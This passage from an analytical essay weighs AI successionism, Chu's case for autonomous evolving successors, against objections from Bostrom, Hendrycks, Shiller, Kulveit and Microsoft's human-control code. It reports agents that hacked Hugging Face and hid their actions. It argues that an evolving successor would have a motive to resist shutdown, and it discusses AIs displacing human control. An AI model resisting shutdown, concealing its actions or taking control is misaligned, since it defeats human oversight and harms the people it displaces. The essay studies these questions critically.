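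In the table, an asterisk marks a verdict inferred from a writer's definition or argument. The writer has not stated it.

| View | Enhanced humans | Uploads | Strange AI | Unconscious AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chu | If they keep evolving* | If they keep evolving* | If it keeps evolving* | Yes, with the right drives* |
| Moravec | Unclear | Yes | Yes* | Unclear |
| Sutton | Yes | Yes* | Yes, if people accept it freely* | Nothing rules it out* |
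| Verdon | Only as a step* | Yes* | If it expands* | Expects it to lose out |
| Hanson | Yes* | Yes | If it finds its life worthwhile* | No* |
| Faggella | If they keep growing* | If they keep growing* | If it keeps growing* | No* |
| Prisco | Yes | Yes | Only if it blends with us* | No* |

Chu's condition excludes some successors that many people would like. Suppose the uploads settle permanently into a simulation of a seaside town, where they are happy and kind to one another. Hanson might wish there were more of them, but he could hardly call their lives bad. Chu would have to say they had failed, because they had stopped evolving.

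Most of these writers are surprisingly untroubled by an AI with strange values. Hanson thinks culture has already changed so much that insisting on his own values makes little sense, and Sutton points out that children always develop values that seem strange to their parents. Neither remark limits how strange the values may become, and neither does Chu's definition.

The views differ more sharply over the unconscious AI. Jezos and bayeslord say we need not worry about "zombie" intelligences, because conscious ones will outcompete them. They suppose that consciousness appears on its own once intelligence reaches some scale. If they are wrong, their own standard of capturing energy would favor the zombie. Chu has the same problem, since he expects artificial minds to be conscious but does not require it. If the unconscious AI also displaced all other life, control succession would be complete,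 but there would be no experiential succession, because nobody would be left to have experiences. Chu could avoid this result by adding consciousness to his definition, but he would then need some way to tell whether a machine has it.

### How large the movement is

In *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (Vox, May 2026), Sigal Samuel argues that people need to create a new humanism before the successionists win. Samuel defines successionists, in a passage Torres quotes, as people who see AI as "our rightful heir" and think it wrong to align AI with human values, since AIs could become our moral superiors. Chu fits the first part of this definition well but the second part less well, because he bases his case on evolution and not on the successors being morally better.

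Torres objects that the label obscures a larger group. Many people in Silicon Valley reject a separate AI species but still want posthumans to take over, provided the posthumans are transformed versions of themselves. On this account, Prisco's Cosmic Humans are in the same category as Chu's Cosmic Beings, and the two camps disagree about which successor to prefer.

Nobody seems to have counted the successionists. In November 2026 Shapiro, who once shared their view, described a "growing, but still small, chorus". Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, also found that the view did not seem popular or common in San Francisco, though she had overheard people say it would be acceptable for all humans to disappear if something better replaced them. She quotes Elon Musk as calling the spread of superintelligence to the stars a success for a "biological bootloader" (a bootloader is a small program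 that starts a larger one). She also discusses an essay by Ginevra Lily Davis, who suggests that creating our successors might fulfill humanity's purpose. That is very nearly Chu's thesis, but Teslo doesn't connect it to him, and Prisco's article on e/acc doesn't mention him either.

Teslo found much more support for what people in San Francisco call handover, in which humanity survives but lets an AI direct its future. This is control succession without experiential succession. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, cites Teslo's estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the AI safety community supports it. The figure is one person's impression, and Teslo had lived in the city for only three weeks when she published her essay. Williams adds that handover is extremely unpopular with the general public, and that Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has denied that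 he or the company supports it. Supporters of handover mostly hope that a benevolent AI would look after people better than people can. Chu would give up control for the sake of evolution in the universe, whether or not people were better off.

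## Objections from human-centric alignment

Supporters of human-centric alignment want advanced AI to serve human values and stay under human authority. Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, took this position at a symposium on creating a worthy successor to humanity. Vox quotes him as saying, "I want AI to be a tool that allows human flourishing!"

In September 2026, Microsoft turned the position into rules with a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct. According to BNN Bloomberg's *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* (2026), the code would require the company's models never to resist correction or shutdown, and to communicate in ways that humans can understand. If a model broke the code to finish its task, that would count as a failure. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, wants AI "to serve humans, not replace them", according to TechRadar's *We need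 an AI that places humanity first*. Microsoft wants the code to guide the models it develops from 2027 on, according to Revell's *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (2026).

A Cosmic Being could hardly follow this code. It has a will to keep evolving, and shutting it down would end its evolution, so it has a motive to resist.

The code also states that Microsoft's AI is "not conscious" and rejects the idea that models might deserve welfare or rights. Anthropic writes in its constitution for Claude that it is "deeply uncertain" whether Claude can develop sentience or moral status. The human-centric position can hold despite that uncertainty. A conscious AI would be owed decent treatment, as every person is, but being owed decent treatment doesn't entitle anyone to run the world.

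Suleyman called the discussion urgent because about 700 OpenAI agents had hacked the open-source platform Hugging Face in July and had sometimes tried to hide what they had done. A code of conduct can't guarantee that this won't happen again. A successionist might conclude that people will lose control whatever rules they write, but this would show only that the loss is likely, while Chu's thesis requires it to be good.

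Few critics of successionism have had Chu in mind. Some of the most relevant work appeared ten years before his book, and much of the rest is a response to the AI boom of the 2020s. The exception is the objection about consent, which Zimmerman, in his review of the book, expects other readers to raise.

### What competition would favor

Chu trusts variation and selection to produce something higher. In *The Future of Human Evolution*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2004) calls this kind of confidence the "Panglossian view", the belief that evolution will probably keep turning out well because it has so far. He thinks the record is weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose life dies out on 99.9 percent of the planets where it starts, before intelligent beings evolve. Those who evolved on the remaining planets would still look back on a long rise from microbes to philosophers. We would see the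 same history whether such a rise was common or very rare, so we can't infer from it how common such rises are.

Even if evolution keeps producing more intelligent and complex things, they may be worthless. Bostrom imagines this happening among uploads:

1. Uploads make many copies of themselves, and engineers learn to split a mind into modules for arithmetic, language and so on.
2. Modules built to a common standard can work with more partners, so they earn more.
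3. Uploads find it cheaper to rent the best modules than to keep their own, and eventually they hire an executive module to make their personal decisions.
4. Uploads who still do their own thinking are like people who knit their own cardigans. They are less efficient, and over time the others outcompete them.

The result could be a rich and technologically advanced economy in which nothing is conscious. Bostrom is troubled that nobody would be there to enjoy the wealth, though he doesn't object to machines replacing biological humans as such. In a milder version, the workers stay conscious, but competition has eliminated humor, love and games, and they spend their lives improving "the eighth decimal of some economic output measure".

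The outsourcers could take over with only a small advantage. Suppose they start as one mind in a million and leave 1 percent more copies per generation than everyone else. They would make up half the population after ln(1,000,000)/ln(1.01) generations, or about 1,390. Uploads could copy themselves almost instantly, so a generation might last a week, in which case this would take less than 27 years.

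Chu thinks industry freed people from the Malthusian trap, but Bostrom argues that the escape may be temporary. It has lasted because people want fewer children than they could support and take more than a decade to raise them. If an uploaded mind copied itself once a week and every copy did the same, there would be more than a billion of them after 30 weeks. No economy grows that fast, so each mind's income would fall toward the cost of running it, leaving no money for hobbies.

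Play and art might survive as signals of fitness, as the peacock's tail does because only a healthy bird can sustain one, though minds that reproduce by copying would have no mates to impress. If an auditor could inspect a mind directly, that would also take fewer resources than having the mind write a poem to show its abilities.

The same thing could happen without uploads. Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that AIs already meet the conditions for natural selection: they vary, new ones inherit features from old ones, and some spread more than others. A company that lets AI make more decisions, with fewer checks, will often beat a more cautious rival, which then has to do the same. Over many rounds this favors "selfish" traits, which expand the influence of AIs at the expense of humans. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*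 (2023), which draws on that paper, gives the example of an AI that helps people develop more intelligent models that happen to be harder to interpret. This reduces people's control even if the AI doesn't intend it.

Selection can also work in people's favor when they do the selecting. Breeders turned wolves into dogs, and customers usually prefer an AI that does what they ask. Bostrom claims only that nobody has good grounds for ruling out the bad outcome, not that it is the default. He also thinks the less efficient minds might survive a struggle by allying permanently with some of the stronger ones.

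Little in Chu's method would prevent the bad outcome. The people who run his contest could discard every candidate that seemed unconscious or cruel, but his definition doesn't require it, and once Cosmic Beings are autonomous, those people no longer decide who gets copied. Bostrom proposes changing which traits succeed, for instance by taxing outsourcing and subsidizing minds that still enjoy things. A country that did this alone would fall behind countries that didn't, so he concludes that only a "singleton", one highest decision-making power for the whole world, could steer evolution in the long run.

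Chu is glad that there is no world government, but he might accept a minimal singleton. Bostrom says a singleton could be as little as a shared moral code that enforces itself, and could leave room for experiments. Without one, Chu's many parallel experiments are the competition that worries Bostrom. Chu could not take comfort in the winners' fitness either, since, as Bostrom points out, a plague that killed every mammal would have proved fitter than the mammals.

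### Why "more evolved" is not enough

Critics of successionism use a forest to illustrate the danger of replacing something people love with something that only fits their description of it. A man walking in the forest says he likes the trees because they smell nice and rustle in the wind. A "forest successionist" offers him plastic plants that smell nicer and rustle more, and calls him backward when he declines. The man's description was accurate but left out most of what he cared about. Nobody knows how to write a complete description of happiness or love.

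Successionists can fairly answer that a better forest wouldn't be plastic. It might have climbable trees as tall as redwoods, plenty of peaches and no mosquitoes. Most people would probably love it because they imagine walking there. The example therefore supports improving a forest for the people who visit it, but gives little support for replacing those people.

The problem gets worse when someone picks a single quantity, such as complexity, and treats more of it as better. One standard measure, Kolmogorov complexity, is the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given string of digits. A short program can produce a million alternating ones and zeros. Random digits almost always need a program about as long as the string itself, because there are far fewer short programs than long strings. Fewer than one in 2^k strings of a given length can be shortened by more than k bits,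 so fewer than one in a million can be shortened by more than 20 bits. By this measure, the most complex universe would be full of noise. Maximizing entropy instead would give a dispersed gas, and minimizing it would give a universe frozen at absolute zero.

A will to evolve can go wrong in much the same way as a drive to maximize complexity, which Chu doesn't propose. A mind that rewrote itself every second would evolve faster than one that stopped to finish a symphony. Functional information, which Wong and colleagues use, is a better measure because noise scores low if it can't perform a function. But someone must first choose the function, and that choice depends on a judgment about what is worth doing.

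The new humanism that Samuel calls for in Vox could start from the principle that value is always value to someone. A galaxy full of evolving machines would then be no better than an empty one unless the machines, or somebody else, could care about what happens there. This is an objection to an unconscious successor but not to a happy one, because the "someone" need not be human.

The philosopher Derek Shiller, in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017), bases his case for replacing humans on the successors' well-being. He argues that humans should arrange their own extinction once they can create artificial beings that would live significantly better lives and use resources more efficiently. Under his proposal, nobody would have to die early, because each generation would have fewer children. The last humans would have their artificial progeny for company.

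Shiller starts from the common view that it is wrong to do great harm to future generations for a small benefit to ourselves, as when people keep heating the planet. But policies on that scale also change who is born, so the wrong must lie in choosing a future with less well-being over one with more, rather than in making particular people worse off than they would have been. If that is right, Shiller argues, we also have reason to choose the happier future when it requires little sacrifice from us. Humans age, fall ill and treat one another cruelly, and designers could create successors that do none of these things. Anyone who still prefers humans may be biased in the way people are when they favor their own sex or race.

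Successionists call this bias speciesism, and the Google co-founder Larry Page accused Elon Musk of it. The comparison with racism is weaker than it sounds. Racists disregard the interests of people who exist, while someone who declines to build a happy machine disregards nobody, since the machine never exists. Shiller could reply that the future victims of climate change don't exist yet either. That is a good answer to people who think we owe the future nothing, but many people think we owe it a great deal and would still like their own descendants to live in it. This is partiality, but few people would call parents bigots for putting their own child before a more gifted stranger. *Why I am not a successionist* takes a similar position, preferring a future with our actual descendants even if it contains less total well-being, though it allows for an AI successor if extinction is nearly certain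 anyway.

Some critics say that people may defend their place in the world without proving that they deserve it. An AI could make the same claim about its own place, so the argument gives little reason to favor humans in a conflict between the two.

In *Why Should We Become Posthuman?*, Vaccari (2019) holds that the only morally compelling reason to become posthuman is that posthumans would be better off, but he finds the argument for that claim fatally flawed.

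Even if Shiller is right, his argument gives Chu little support. It assumes that people can choose their successors' traits, whereas Chu would rather let new minds emerge. It also depends on the successors having good lives, which Chu's definition doesn't mention. *Should The Future Be Human?* takes a middle position, that AIs would be more acceptable as successors if they were conscious, lived as distinct individuals, and had art and curiosity. Chu could add these conditions to his definition, but he would then be putting limits on evolution.

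### Who may decide for everyone

Creating Cosmic Beings could change the lives of billions of people, perhaps for the worse. Zimmerman expects some readers to resist the project because those people will not have given informed consent. Chu seems to know that most would refuse, since on Zimmerman's reading he recognizes that a large majority will not adopt transhumanism and in effect appeals to scientific, industrial and financial elites who might. Zimmerman suggests that these elites may feel the lack of a higher goal most acutely. Even if they do, needing a purpose does not give them authority over other people's descendants.

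Jan Kulveit similarly argues in *The Memetics of AI Successionism* that most people want their children to inherit the future, so the main ways to bring about any kind of succession are force and trickery. He adds that people alive today have no right to choose extinction for everyone who might come later. Shiller also rules out forcing replacement on people who don't want it, a restriction that might in practice postpone replacement forever.

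Chu's supporters can reply that nobody asked the world's consent for the Industrial Revolution, and that requiring everyone to agree would let one person block anything. AI companies that promise human control haven't asked humanity either. Microsoft allowed six weeks for public comment on its code. But consent matters more when a step is harder to undo. People who dislike Microsoft's rules can campaign for different ones next year, which they couldn't do after control succession.

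Irreversibility also limits Chu's answer to the precautionary principle, which forbids a project until its promoters have addressed concerns about what might go wrong. According to Zimmerman, Chu points out that if people had followed this principle for the past 150 years, many of the most beneficial technologies would never have appeared. Chu is probably right, since early cars, X-rays and airplanes all hurt people before anyone knew how to make them safe.

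Past technologies became safer because people could see the damage and change the design. Societies adopted leaded gasoline and ozone-depleting refrigerants, for example, then phased them out after learning how harmful they were. People would have no such second chance with a successor they couldn't switch off. Chu's own "negative pragmatism" depends on somebody being able to get rid of what doesn't work. The record of past technologies also can't rule out extinction, because nobody would be alive to examine it if one of them had killed everyone.

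Chu's best answer is that waiting can be irreversible too, if a war or an asteroid ends humanity first. But the natural risk of extinction over a century is small, and people can reduce the larger man-made risks without building a successor. They could even follow much of Chu's program in the meantime, because breeding and testing artificial minds is reversible for as long as someone can reliably shut them down. Chu and Microsoft could therefore agree about the early stages. They would disagree once a candidate was ready to become autonomous, and Chu doesn't specify in his definition what it should have to prove before people give up control.

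### A comforting belief

In October 2025, Kulveit offered an explanation of why successionism might spread whether or not it is true. Most people who build advanced AI know the argument that minds much more powerful than ours may escape our control, yet they keep building it and want to think of themselves as good. This conflict is uncomfortable, and Kulveit expects people to be drawn to ideas that relieve it. Successionism relieves it very well, because builders who accept it can see themselves as heroes on the right side of history and believe that the future will be good.

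Kulveit describes other sources of discomfort that reach beyond the laboratories. People are sad to imagine human achievements becoming obsolete, and they dread the thought of extinction. Centuries of experience have also taught them that technology usually makes life better, which is hard to reconcile with warnings about AI. Kulveit thinks culture responds to these tensions through a process like biological evolution, in which old ideas are recombined until some combination catches on. These ideas include contempt for human beings and the image of AIs as our children. AIs may now help spread the result, since chatbot personas that claim to be conscious can win people's protection and attention.

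One reader objected that it is bad form to psychologize opponents before answering their arguments, and that somebody could write much the same essay about AI safety. The objection is fair, since people who warn of catastrophe may enjoy feeling that they know a terrible secret, and the catastrophe could still be real. Kulveit explicitly sets aside whether successionism is true, though he gives brief counterarguments in an appendix. His account is more useful for judging how strongly the belief's popularity counts as evidence for it. If many engineers at an AI company came to favor succession, their agreement would be weaker evidence than the same agreement among people who had no such work to justify.

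This explanation fits Chu himself rather badly. He published in 2014, before these pressures were strong, and he had no AI laboratory to justify. But he had earlier gone through a crisis of meaning, so the belief may have comforted him too, in an older and more religious way. He is at least candid about wanting it to comfort others.

Kulveit also accuses successionists of defending a modest claim and then acting on a bolder one. The modest claim is that some form of succession may happen one day and may even be desirable. Kulveit doesn't reject this, and he allows that a wiser humanity might choose to hand over to successors after long reflection. The bold claim is that the succession we are likely to get, if nobody prevents it, is good. Much of Chu's case, including the killer whale and the Overman, supports only the modest claim. But when Chu writes that the posthuman era is already upon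 us, he needs the bold claim, so he would have to show that the minds likely to emerge from today's competing companies deserve to take over.
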